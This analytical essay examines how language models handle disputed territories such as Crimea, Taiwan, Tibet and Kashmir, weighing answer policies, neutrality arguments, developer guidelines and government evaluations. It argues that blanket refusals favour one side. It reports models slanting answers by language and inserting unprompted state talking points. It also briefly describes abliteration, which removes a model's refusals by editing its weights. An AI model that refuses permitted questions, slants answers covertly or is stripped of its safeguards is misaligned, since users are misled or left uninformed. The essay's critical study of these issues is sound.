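When a model refuses to answer a question about disputed territory, it favours the side that benefits from the user knowing less. In the dispute between Russia and Ukraine, a refusal doesn't tell users outside Russia that most states reject Russia's claim. Users inside Russia can easily find the official answer elsewhere, but not the Ukrainian one. A model that confirms that Japan is a country but won't discuss Taiwan also casts doubt on Taiwan's statehood.

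Following whoever controls the territory favors Moscow and Taipei, while following the majority of states favors Kyiv and Beijing. None of the six policies favors both Kyiv and Taipei, so a developer who wants to side with both has to justify it on other grounds, such as Russia's use of force or Taiwan's elections. Ukraine's own government doesn't hold this combination of positions. *Five One-Chinas* (Herscovitch, 2025), a survey of every UN member's position, lists Ukraine among the states that affirm Chinese sovereignty over Taiwan.

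Herscovitch found that 142 of the 193 UN members took that view on 1 January 2025, and 119 of them also endorsed Beijing's one-China principle. Another 40 recognised the government in Beijing but only acknowledged, respected or took note of its claim. The remaining 11 recognised Taipei, as did Vatican City, which is not a UN member, bringing the total to the 12 governments listed in The Straits Times' *Taiwan's 12 remaining diplomatic allies*. The number was still 12 in October 2026, according to Greater Belize Media's *Taiwan's Shrinking Circle of Allies Includes Belize* (2026).

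A clear majority of states endorse Beijing's claim to Taiwan, but the 40 that stop short of that produce more than half of the world's economic output. Recognition by other states also may not decide whether a place is a country. Under the 1933 Montevideo Convention, which lawyers often cite, a state needs a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to deal with other states. By that test, Taiwan's self-government matters more than its 12 diplomatic partners.

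For Crimea, a developer might count votes in the UN General Assembly, but the results vary:

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Share of all 193 members in favour | Share of yes and no votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace in Ukraine, February 2025 | 93 | 18 | 65 | 48% | 84% |
| Human rights in occupied areas, 80th session (committee) | 78 | 15 | 74 | 40% | 84% |
| Lasting peace in Ukraine, February 2026 | 107 | 12 | 51 | 55% | 90% |

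The first result comes from a UN press release, the second from Kyiv Post's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution on Human Rights in Occupied Crimea*, and the third from the UN's *General Assembly Marks ‘Grim’ Fourth Anniversary of War in Ukraine*. Under a policy that requires more than half of all members, Ukraine passes only in 2026, but it wins all three votes by a wide margin if abstentions don't count.

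These votes are a poor measure of who governments think owns Crimea. The Gulf states explained their February 2026 abstention by the peace talks then under way. *US abstains in UN vote voicing support for Ukraine* (Arab News, 2026) reports that the United States wanted a separate vote on the paragraphs about territorial integrity and international law, but the Assembly rejected this. Formal recognition of the annexation is a better measure, and very few states have given it.

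Stating who controls a territory without saying who holds legal title to it has a good precedent in diplomacy, where negotiators often set title aside to stop a war. The American peace framework for Ukraine avoids legal recognition and resembles the Korean armistice, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, which cites The New York Times. But a user who asks whether Crimea is part of Russia and reads that Russia governs it may well take that as a yes.

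### Tibet

Two policies that many people would expect to agree give different answers to the question "Is Tibet part of China?" One policy, counting diplomatic recognitions, gives a plain yes because no government recognises Tibet as an independent state.

If a model instead attributes claims to those who make them, its answer depends on whose claims count. If only governments count, China is the sole claimant and the model reports only Beijing's view. If Tibetans count too, the model reports Beijing's claim that Tibet has been Chinese for centuries, the exile administration's request for autonomy, and the view of Tibetans who want independence. Readers of that longer answer could easily conclude that states disagree about Tibet as they do about Taiwan. But a plain yes to whether Tibet is part of China leaves out that many Tibetans reject Beijing's account and that Tibetans have never had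 a vote on Tibet's status.

The wording of the question also matters. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* tested models with "Is China justified to govern Tibet?" Diplomatic recognition doesn't settle that question, because governments recognise each other's borders for many reasons unrelated to justice. The most accurate policy for Tibet is probably for the model to state current recognition in its own voice and attribute claims about history and self-determination to those who make them. The developer then has to decide which parts of each question fall into each category.

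### The case that neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no AI system can avoid favouring some political views over others. They write about politics in general, with mostly American examples. For territory, the argument needs four premises:

1. Every answer uses names, and every map draws lines, that presuppose a position.
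2. Somebody must decide which questions are in dispute, and that decision takes a side.
3. Somebody must decide whose claims to report, and that takes a side too.
4. Equal space for each claim misleads readers when most states reject one of them, while unequal space takes a side.

If all four are true, every answer about territory favours somebody.

### Names, maps and scoring rules

The best evidence for the first premise comes from Ko's study of October 2026. Two versions of NVIDIA's Bolt and two of Alibaba's Qwen judged 16 pairs of statements. In each pair, one statement was closer to Taipei's position and the other was closer to Beijing's. Ko then rewrote the statements, replacing "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" and using the People's Republic's full name. Every model's score rose by 0.10 to 0.33 on the scale from −1 (Beijing) to +1 (Taipei).

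In seven of the pairs, Ko changed only the name of the subject, and the original Bolt still gained 0.17 in Traditional characters, 0.24 in Simplified characters and 0.05 in English. Ko's clearest example is the sentence "Taiwan is part of the PRC" in Simplified characters. Bolt's probability of "yes" fell from 0.91 to 0.23 when Ko changed the subject to the Republic of China (Taiwan).

The new name can change a tester's verdict. Bolt's score in Simplified characters rose from 0.05, too close to zero to show a preference, to 0.24 with the new wording, which shows a clear preference for Taipei. But the order of the models stayed the same, as did most of the gap between the two scripts, so comparing models is safer than claiming how biased any one of them is.

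Ko suggests two explanations. Mainland writers constantly repeat that Taiwan is part of China but rarely have reason to write that the Republic of China is part of the PRC, so the new sentence doesn't match the familiar formula. Alternatively, the longer name may be a cue that the text comes from a Taiwanese source. The name doesn't always shift answers in Taipei's favor, though. Adding "(Taiwan)" to a question about whether the Republic of China is a sovereign state lowered Bolt's probability of "yes" in Traditional characters from 0.87 to 0.65.

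The best reply to the first premise is that some names presuppose much less than others. Beijing and Taipei both use the name "Taiwan", and Moscow and Kyiv both use "Crimea". A developer can use the names that all parties share, and give each party's name where they share none, as with Dokdo and Takeshima. "China" is not a shared name for the PRC, because the constitution in Taipei doesn't use it that way, but a developer can write "the People's Republic of China" instead. Maps are harder. A dotted line with a footnote works in most countries, but Indian law doesn't allow it, so the premise holds for a map of Kashmir in India.

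Evaluators' rules also reflect positions on territory. Ko applied two keyword-based scoring systems, one of them Ko's own, to 1,152 answers about Taiwan and related subjects. One system failed 420 answers and the other 547. The rules worked as intended for the original Qwen, since 206 of its 211 failed answers asserted Beijing's position. But 132 of the 182 failed answers from the two versions of Bolt did not assert that position.

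Some of those answers attributed the claim to Beijing, but in wording that the list of exceptions didn't quite match. Others denied the claim. Sixteen answers failed only because a sentence such as "Taiwan is not part of the PRC" contains a banned phrase. The rules also list "I cannot take sides" as a sign of censorship, although no answer in the study used it. An AI assistant sorted the failed answers without a second rater, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Still, a developer who trained a model to pass such a test would teach it not to attribute claims.

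### Taiwan's constitution as a reference

Ko concludes that every test of political stance needs a declared reference, and proposes using the constitution of the Republic of China as the reference for factual questions about Taiwan's status. Every president since the first direct election in 1996, whatever their party, has taken office under it, and the courts apply it. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, concedes that the constitution isn't neutral but considers it common ground for Taiwan's parties, unlike any party's programme.

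Crimea is a fair test of the proposal. Every Russian president since 1996 has also taken office under the same constitution, Russian courts apply it, and the parties in parliament accept it. If that were enough to make a constitution the reference for a territorial dispute, the correct answer would be that Crimea is Russian.

Ko could reply that Taiwan's voters choose their government freely. This important difference gives a democrat a reason to respect the constitution, but it doesn't make it common ground with Beijing, the other party to the dispute. Ko also pairs the constitution with "governing reality", but that can't exclude the Russian case, because Russia governs Crimea.

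Taiwan's constitution doesn't always match what its government controls. It defines the country's territory by its "existing national boundaries", so a model that used it to answer who has sovereignty over Shanghai would have to repeat Taipei's old claim to the mainland.

The control policy gives the same answers as the constitution to most of the questions Ko has in mind, such as who governs Kinmen or whether the PRC has jurisdiction over Taiwan, and anyone can check those answers. The constitution matters mainly for names and legal title, where it states one side's official position. It is still a sensible reference for a model that serves Taiwan's public, as long as the developer declares it. Ko also recommends that testers publish their reference answers, score opinions separately from facts, vary the names in their questions, and read an answer before failing it. These recommendations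 would work for any territory.

### What counts as a dispute, and who is a party

Governments often disagree about whether a territorial dispute exists, and the one that controls the territory tends to deny it. RIA Novosti Crimea, a Russian state news service, reported in October 2026 that President Putin regards the question of Crimea as closed for good, while Ukraine considers the peninsula temporarily occupied. Japan denies that there is a dispute over the Senkakus, which it governs, but insists that there is one over the islets that South Korea governs. A model that calls such a territory disputed therefore contradicts one of the governments, even if it reports neither side's claims.

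Researchers have to make the same decision. Kim and Kim sorted their questions into factual and disputable ones before testing any model. Fisher and colleagues decided that questions about the rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights needed direct answers, so they considered Claude 3.5 Sonnet too cautious for presenting several viewpoints on 68.8 per cent of them. Most readers will probably agree, but this was the researchers' own judgement.

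International courts can determine whether a dispute exists without deciding who is right. In 1924 the Permanent Court of International Justice defined a dispute as "a disagreement on a point of law or fact" or a conflict of legal views or interests. Its successor, the International Court of Justice, held in 1950 that a government can't end a dispute by denying that it exists. A developer could likewise treat a territory as disputed whenever one government formally claims land that another governs.

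That rule covers Crimea, Taiwan, Kashmir and both sets of islands, wherever the developer is based. Its weakness is that a government can create a dispute just by making a claim, as Russia did with four more Ukrainian regions in 2022. To guard against this, the model has to report both the claim and how far other states accept it. With that addition, the reply to the second premise is strong.

The third premise is harder to answer. Counting only widely recognised states as parties would leave out the government that runs Taiwan, while counting any group would give a handful of activists the same standing as a country. A reasonable rule would include every government that governs or formally claims the territory, and every movement with demonstrable support among the inhabitants. Under this rule, Taipei qualifies because it governs Taiwan, and supporters of Kashmiri independence qualify if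 polls or elections show that they have popular support.

The rule fails in cases like Tibet. Tibetans abroad elect the exile administration, but people in Tibet can't vote in those elections or safely tell a pollster that they support the administration. The rule therefore lets a government remove a movement from the model's answer by suppressing evidence of its support. The developer could waive the requirement for places without free expression, but would then have to judge which places those are, and Beijing would object to the result. Publishing the rule lets others criticize the developer's choice, but the developer is still choosing between the parties.

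### When equal space misleads

Fisher and colleagues use the term "both-sidesism" for treating a less credible view as equally valid. An answer that gives one paragraph to Russia's claim to Crimea and one to Ukraine's, and nothing more, implies that the claims are equally valid.

A model can report both Russia's and Ukraine's claims to Crimea, and add that few states have recognised the Russian annexation, without deciding who is right. Even Vladimir Konstantinov, the speaker of Crimea's parliament, treats American legal recognition as something that may come with a peace agreement, though he also asserts that the whole world has accepted the 2014 referendum in practice.

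The reply requires the developer to add the same kind of fact in every territorial dispute. If a model reports the international response to Russia's claim but omits the 142 states that support Beijing's position on Taiwan, its selection of facts favors one side. The number of states supporting a claim also doesn't determine whether it is legally stronger. But a developer who accepts these conditions can avoid false balance without endorsing a claim.

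### Neutrality by degrees

The replies weaken the second and fourth premises considerably, and the first for most text. The third keeps much of its force. Fisher and colleagues also make arguments that would apply even to a perfect list of parties. The midpoint between two sides is itself a position, so it isn't neutral. Doing nothing favours the stronger side, including in international conflicts. Training text and human raters introduce biases, and a model that is balanced on average can still give one user a slanted answer.

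The argument about doing nothing proves less than it seems to. A referee who applies the rules equally is still neutral in one important sense, even if the stronger team wins. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge a related view, that a policy can be neutral in how people justify it even if its results aren't, but they point out that such a justification itself rests on values, such as tolerance.

Their conclusion is also milder than their title. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they hold that neutrality is a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways to approximate it. Most have a counterpart among the policies on territory:

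| Technique | What it involves | Nearest counterpart on territory |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declining to answer | Refusal |
| Avoidance | Answering a related question | Control |
| Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable views | Attribution |
| Output transparency | Taking a side and labelling it | Majority or UN, if the model names its basis |
| Uniform neutrality | Answering alike whoever asks | Every policy except local law |
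| Reflective neutrality | Mirroring the user's own views | Local law, with the country in place of the user |
| System transparency | Publishing the system's biases | Any policy that the developer publishes |
| Neutrality through diversity | Many systems with different biases | National models side by side |

Uniform and reflective neutrality are incompatible. Fisher and colleagues write uniform neutrality as M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L), where M is the system, x is the question, and K and L are two sets of information about users, such as their locations. A system designed to follow local law violates this condition, because its answer about Crimea depends on the user's country.

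Neutrality through diversity is one of the better arguments available to the governments behind national models. If China's model gives China's view and India's gives India's, people can compare them as they compare newspapers. But Fisher and colleagues add that users need to know each system's bias, and few developers anywhere publish a full account of their models' political positions. Users also need access to more than one system, and those in mainland China can't readily use the main American chatbots.

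In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define neutrality without requiring a midpoint between positions. They compare answers by how people on each side of an issue rate them. First they discard any answer if another has higher approval in one group and no lower approval in the other. The neutral answer is the remaining one with the smallest difference in approval between the groups.

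Invented ratings for "Is Crimea part of Russia?" show how this works. Approval runs from 0 to 1:

| Answer | Russians | Ukrainians | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Who governs Crimea, and nothing else | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Both claims, with attribution | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| A refusal | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

The refusal has a difference of zero, but the method discards it because both groups prefer the attributed answer. The method then selects the attributed answer, which has a difference of 0.05.

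Stray and colleagues asked 7,434 people in the United States to rate answers on 20 issues such as abortion and gun control. The answer that most often came out as neutral gave each side one short paragraph and closed with a sentence about reasonable disagreement. The two sides' approval of it differed by less than 5 per cent on average, and was less than 10 per cent lower than their approval of an answer written entirely for their own side. Partisans may therefore want one-sided models less than developers fear.

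The result may not apply to territory. Stray and colleagues deliberately asked about values and left out factual disputes, but a question about Crimea also involves facts and law, so two groups could both approve of an answer that is wrong. The method also requires a list of groups, which means someone must still decide who counts as a party. Finally, it requires people who can answer freely, and a Russian who approves of the statement that Crimea is Ukrainian has good reason not to tell a researcher.

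### What outsiders can check

Much of the disagreement about neutrality comes from using the word for three different properties. Neutral wording means that an answer's terms and sentences don't assume one party's claim is correct. Neutral treatment means that the model applies the same policy to similar disputes and to all users. Neutral effect means that the answers don't strengthen one party's position in practice.

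Outsiders can check a model's wording by reading its answers. They need a published list of terms and, ideally, readers from each side of the dispute who don't know which model wrote each answer. Ko's results show why keyword matching isn't enough and why testers should try several names for the same place.

Consistent treatment is the easiest property to test, because the tester doesn't need to know who owns the territory. The tester asks the same question about many disputes, in several languages and from several locations, and records which policy each answer follows. A developer can state the standard in advance. For example, the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reproduces, calls for the best case a position's defenders would make, followed by opposing views, even for positions the model agrees with.

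Existing tests suggest that many models would do badly. Research at Johns Hopkins University, which Ko cites, found that when asked about a border dispute, models gave India-aligned answers in Hindi and China-aligned answers in Chinese. Researchers have also built a dataset, BorderLines, to test whether answers about disputed territory stay the same across languages, according to *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025). *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* reports that language affected answers about the war in Ukraine in all three models tested, and that the effect didn't depend on any single pair of statements.

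The nine models in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* didn't follow any of the six policies consistently. Eight answered that Crimea belongs to Ukraine, which fits the majority and UN policies. On Kashmir, eight gave pro-India answers, which none of the six policies would produce outside India. Seven of those eight switched sides in at least one rewording of the question. The prompts pushed the models to pick a side, so ordinary users may get more balanced answers.

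An average consistency score can hide the most important failure. Suppose a Chinese model attributes each claim to the party making it in nine territorial disputes, but states Beijing's claim as fact in the tenth, on Taiwan. It is 90 per cent consistent, but the one exception is the dispute involving its developer's own country. Testers should therefore name the exceptions. They also have to decide which disputes are similar enough to compare, since a developer could reasonably treat a recent annexation by force differently from a border that was never agreed.

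Neutrality of effect is the hardest kind to check. Experiments can measure how far an answer moves people's opinions shortly after they read it, but not what millions of such answers do to a negotiation or a war. They also need a baseline. The same account of both claims to Crimea may move a Russian student towards Ukraine's position and a Ukrainian student towards Russia's, if each had previously heard only their own country's side. Whether that counts as neutral depends on whether the baseline should be what the students believed before, what they would have read elsewhere, or what the evidence supports.

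## Who decides for a given model

Suppose a German travel company builds a booking assistant on a Qwen model that Alibaba has published for download, and a customer asks it whether Taiwan is part of China. Five parties can influence the answer, but none fully controls it.

| Party | What it can change | What it can't change |
|---|---|---|
| China's internet regulator | Whether Alibaba may offer the model to the public in China, and what Alibaba must correct first | A copy running in Germany |
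| Alibaba | The training text, the later training, and whether to publish the weights | A copy that somebody has already downloaded |
| The travel company | The choice of model, further training, the system prompt, filters and web search | What Alibaba trained the model on |
| Testers | What buyers, officials and journalists know about the model | The model itself |
| The customer | The wording and language of the question, and whether to use another assistant | Instructions and filters that the customer can't see |

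The Chinese regulator's influence in Germany depends on whether Alibaba trains one model for both China and Germany. If it does, German customers also get the answers Alibaba prepared for a Chinese test.

If the travel company rented a model from OpenAI instead, OpenAI would keep much more control, because the model would stay on servers that OpenAI runs or supervises. OpenAI could retrain or withdraw the model after the assistant had launched. Under its *Model Spec* (2025), a published description of how its models should behave, OpenAI can also add standing instructions that the travel company may never see.

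### What survives a download

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over how others use the model, but the developer's earlier choices stay in the parameters. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's testing centre CAISI, covers an open-weight model from the Chinese company formerly called Zhipu. CAISI warns that anyone who runs such a model on their own machines can get around its safeguards. One method, called abliteration, alters the parameters so that the model stops refusing.

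Ko found that altered versions of Qwen and Bolt that no longer refused could still give answers that favored Beijing. CEIAS cites the study R1dacted, which found censorship in DeepSeek-R1 even when researchers ran the downloaded weights themselves. Colville and colleagues report that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance from them.

Removing a position takes deliberate work. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained on about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 topics that China censors. In one demonstration, Perplexity asked how Taiwan's independence might affect the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. The original model responded with Beijing's position on Taiwan, while the retrained one discussed the risk to chip supplies. Perplexity had to decide what counted as a good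 answer, so its choices replaced DeepSeek's.

Our travel company probably won't go to that trouble for a question that few customers ask. It could add a few sentences to the system prompt, but only if it knew there was something to correct. That was enough to reverse the position of Ko's altered Qwen model. The first developer often decides the answer because nobody later in the chain has looked at it.

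### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written down

OpenAI ranks instructions in five levels. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them in a conversation. OpenAI's system-level rules come next, followed by instructions from the company that deploys the model, then the user's. Guidelines rank last, and context alone can override them.

The rule that a model should take an objective point of view is a user-level default, so either the deploying company or the user can override it. In OpenAI's example, a company instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. If a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the model should say no and argue against it, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. By the same logic, our travel company could have the model treat Taiwan as a Chinese province, or as an independent country, without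 telling its customers. OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT, its own consumer product, where it doesn't want third parties to introduce biases or omissions that undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

Without such an instruction, the model should present the strongest arguments for each significant view and weight each view by how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. Both criteria favour Ukraine's claim to Crimea. They are harder to apply to Taiwan, because most governments endorse Beijing's claim, while the evidence about who governs the island supports Taipei. OpenAI doesn't explain which criterion takes priority when they conflict. None of the examples in its sections on objectivity, opposing perspectives and controversial topics is about territory.

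OpenAI calls refusing to discuss a polarising topic "itself a form of agenda", on the grounds that silence endorses the status quo. One of its examples of a bad answer responds to a question about Tiananmen Square by suggesting another topic, much as DeepSeek's filter does. But this rule is only a guideline, so a booking assistant could decline the question about Taiwan as off-topic and still comply.

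OpenAI promises that localising its consumer products won't override any rule above the guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance". It also promises to be transparent when it changes a model's behaviour significantly because of local laws, especially where human rights are at stake. A government could therefore change what ChatGPT writes about a border, and OpenAI would be committed to disclosing the change somewhere, though not necessarily in the answer. Companies that build their own products on OpenAI's models don't have to make the same promise.

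These details come from the October 2025 edition. OpenAI has revised the document several times since. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention one change that matters for questions about territory, an August 2026 clarification of how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The question "When did Crimea rejoin Russia?" contains such a premise, and a model that simply answers "2014" accepts it.

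The latest edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, is organised around five values, including honesty and respect for people's own decisions. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* compares it with the previous edition and finds the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that users and deploying companies may still explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but that the model must not infer one from what it thinks a person wants to hear. A question in Russian should therefore not be enough to make the model give Moscow's position. It may still do so, since OpenAI concedes that its current models don't fully follow the document, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

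Anthropic relies more on general principles. It uses *Claude's constitution* in training and treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave, but warns that Claude may not always live up to it. Anthropic trains Claude to treat political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour, a principle it traces to the constitution. On its own platforms, Anthropic wants Claude not to volunteer political opinions, and to present several perspectives where people lack "empirical or moral consensus". Claude should be able to describe each side's view in terms that side would accept.

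For Kashmir this leads to an answer that an Indian and a Pakistani reader could both recognise. Crimea is harder, because Anthropic doesn't specify whose disagreement is enough to prevent a consensus. If Russia's objection is enough, Claude should present two perspectives. If General Assembly votes amount to a consensus, Claude should state the majority's view and report Russia's as a minority one. The constitution's warning against false balance favours the second approach.

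The constitution lets Claude answer within a framework that is clear from context, for example by explaining what a religious teaching means to believers. Claude can therefore honestly say that Aksai Chin is part of Ladakh under Indian law, without taking a side on who the territory belongs to. But the constitution's guidance on even-handedness has no rule for disputed territory or for countries whose law prescribes the answer. Anthropic would have to decide case by case, and may already be doing so in India, where the national mapping agency has objected to its maps.

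### A government that buys models

Governments can influence models through purchasing rules as well as bans. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two conditions for language models that federal agencies purchase. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily find out about them.

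The White House budget office (OMB) turned the order into purchasing rules in a memorandum of 11 December, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies have to put the two principles into their contracts and get documents from the seller, including an acceptable use policy and a description of the model. They also need a way for users to report bad answers. The Department of Energy (2026) issued its own implementing instructions in May. Under the order, a seller that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

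Neither the order nor the memorandum specifies how a model should answer questions about Taiwan or Crimea, so they don't mandate positions on territory. On Taiwan, truth-seeking would favour reporting the conflicting claims. The neutrality condition adds little, since the island's status doesn't divide Americans along party lines.

The conditions are harder to apply where the US government has its own position on geography. In January 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to call the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America". An agency that buys an assistant to draft federal documents will expect the new name, but a Mexican reader is unlikely to consider it neutral. The two principles don't specify which name complies.

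The American policy resembles Russia's offer of state support in exchange for an assessment, because both governments attach content conditions to public money, but it is much looser. It has no list of approved values and no state institute whose approval every seller needs, and a developer can ignore it and still sell to everyone except the federal government. But companies prefer to train one model for all their customers, so a federal condition could also affect what the general public reads.

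NIST, the standards agency that includes CAISI, lists an agreement for CAISI to support evaluations when agencies procure models for USAi, a federal AI platform. Nothing indicates that CAISI currently uses questions about territory to decide which models agencies can buy. If it did, the United States would have its own territorial test, at least for federal sales.

### Whose answer key

CAISI scores Chinese models on how far they agree with Beijing. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed CAISI to evaluate them, and CAISI published its first results that September. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives as the American models in the comparison.

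The underlying rates are lower than that ratio might suggest. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 12 per cent of its Chinese answers and 5 per cent of its English ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models. The test consisted of 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

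In its later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI defined the score as the average percentage of the party's talking points that a model agrees with in each answer. An answer that agreed with one of four listed talking points would score 25 per cent. CAISI had added questions and talking points by then, so Kimi's 26 per cent in Chinese doesn't show that it was twice as slanted as DeepSeek V3.1.

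The answer key reflects what the US government and its partners consider Beijing's line. Citing a government memo, Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* describes a similar, earlier American exercise. The State and Commerce Departments put a standard set of questions in Chinese and English to models including Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1, and found them more likely than American models to support Beijing's claims in the South China Sea.

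An American answer key is not necessarily wrong. For many questions, the evidence is strong whoever wrote the test. An answer denying that soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989 is wrong by any reasonable standard. Territorial questions need more care. In 2016, in a case brought by the Philippines, an arbitral tribunal ruled that China had no legal basis for historic rights to resources across most of the South China Sea. The tribunal did not decide who owns the islands there, and the United States takes no position on their ownership. A key could therefore mark the claim to historic rights as legally wrong, but marking China's claim to the islands as wrong would go further than either the tribunal or the US government has.

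The score also measures agreement only with Beijing's narratives, and CAISI published no equivalent for American talking points. A model that recited the State Department's position on every question could therefore score zero. CAISI calls models with high scores "censored", but a model can agree with Beijing without being censored, because Beijing's narratives include some accurate statements, such as that the PRC holds China's seat at the UN. A fairer test would check each talking point against evidence, score attributed claims separately, and include narratives from Washington and Taipei.

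The tester's employer also has an interest in the result. When the DeepSeek evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". This interest gives outsiders a reason to ask for the full list of questions and talking points before they rely on the score. It doesn't invalidate the numbers, and academic studies have also found that Chinese models are more restrictive on Chinese politics.

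Test results are of little use if they aren't published in time. A former State Department official recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leadership was indecisive. CAISI also doesn't always report on political narratives. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 covers general ability, hacking, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, but has no section on agreement with Beijing. A company that wants to know how GLM-5.2 answers questions about Taiwan has to test the model itself or rely on someone else's results.

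### States

States can point out that they have long decided what schools teach, which maps are legal and what broadcasters may transmit. Many people would rather have their own government make those decisions than a company in California or Hangzhou. A government can also argue that a foreign chatbot that disputes the country's borders in millions of conversations influences its politics but is accountable to nobody there.

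Beijing and Moscow also invoke the principle of non-intervention, which forbids states to interfere in each other's internal affairs. This principle supports them less than they suggest, because it binds states rather than companies. The International Court of Justice also held, in its 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, that unlawful intervention involves coercion, and a model's statement about Crimea doesn't coerce anyone. Article 2(7) of the UN Charter limits the UN, so it doesn't bind OpenAI either.

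Governments can still regulate or block a foreign service under their own law, but human rights treaties limit how they do so. Russia and India are parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the freedom to receive information "regardless of frontiers". They may restrict that freedom only by law and where necessary, for instance to protect national security or public order. China has signed but not ratified the treaty.

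Exported models show a weakness in the states' case. If each country should decide what its own public reads about territory, China has no better claim to settle the German customer's question than the United States has to settle one in Shanghai. When the regulator in Beijing approves a model that Alibaba then releases worldwide, it influences a hotel booking in Hamburg, perhaps without intending to, and the Germans affected have no way to object to its decision.

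### Developers

A developer can apply one rule to Crimea, Taiwan and Kashmir in every language and country where it operates. Governments rarely do this because each makes an exception for its own claims. A developer can also publish the rule, test its models against it and correct them within weeks. Someone has to choose the defaults, and only the developer works on the whole model.

Nobody elected OpenAI, Anthropic or Alibaba, and OpenAI acknowledges in *Collective alignment* (2025) that no single person or institution should define how an ideal AI behaves for everyone. The company surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave, found that they largely agreed with its Model Spec, and changed some of the parts they disagreed with.

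A survey like this is a poor way to settle territorial questions. A sample of 1,000 that mirrored the world's population would include about three people from Taiwan and 170 from mainland China:

1,000 × 23 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 3

1,000 × 1.4 billion ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 170

Even a representative survey would favour the larger country, and OpenAI would still choose which changes to adopt.

Atlas publishers and newspapers have no public mandate either, as developers could point out. This is acceptable as long as readers can compare many publishers and see who published what. But a few developers supply the models behind thousands of apps, and the German customer may not know that Alibaba was involved.

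### The UN or an international panel

The UN has better standing than any developer to decide sovereignty questions, because nearly every government belongs to it. Developers can also use its existing decisions for Crimea, but those decisions don't settle who holds sovereignty over Taiwan or Kashmir. Vetoes make a binding Security Council decision on any of the three very unlikely.

The UN's newest AI body, a scientific panel of 40 experts that the General Assembly created in August 2025, has no mandate to decide how a chatbot should describe a border. Its reports are supposed to be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

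A separate panel could write reference answers for contested territories, but governments would first have to agree on which territories are contested. Japan denies that the Senkaku Islands are contested, and China would probably refuse to sit on a panel with Taiwan. A panel without China and India would be easier to set up, but neither government would accept the panel's answers about its own borders.

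Chinese and Japanese historians began a joint study of their countries' history in 2006. When they published their work in 2010, they presented the two sides' papers side by side instead of as one account, and left out the section on the period after 1945 at China's request. A panel could similarly collect each government's own statement of its claim, which developers could attribute accurately, but it would probably have to leave out the most sensitive entries at a government's request.

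Just Security describes a network in which the United States and nine other members, including the United Kingdom, share methods for evaluating models. The members could agree on how to detect a slant, for instance by asking a model the same question in five languages, without having to agree on who owns Crimea. China and Russia are not members, so a common method would be most persuasive to governments that are already suspicious of Chinese and Russian models.

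### Users

Leaving the decision to users means no one has to be appointed to make it. Users can compare chatbots, ask for the other side's case or switch products, and a developer known for slanted answers could lose customers.

Users often can't detect a slant from one conversation. CEPA, a research institute in Washington, reports that in Policy Genome's audit DeepSeek's answers about the war in Ukraine were largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several of its Russian answers supported Kremlin talking points. Someone who asks only in Russian doesn't see the more accurate answers. CEPA also describes an Estonian report in which DeepSeek, when asked about the killings in Bucha, added without prompting that China "has consistently supported peace and dialogue". A reader may notice that sentence because it is out of place, but would have no similar clue that a fact was missing.

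Users also need to know which models they are choosing between. Colville and colleagues warn that people in the EU could encounter Chinese government narratives under the AI Act's current provisions, which don't require an assistant to tell users which model it runs on. Even well-informed users may pick the chatbot that agrees with them. User choice is therefore more useful as a check on others who decide than as a replacement for them.

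### Naming the authority

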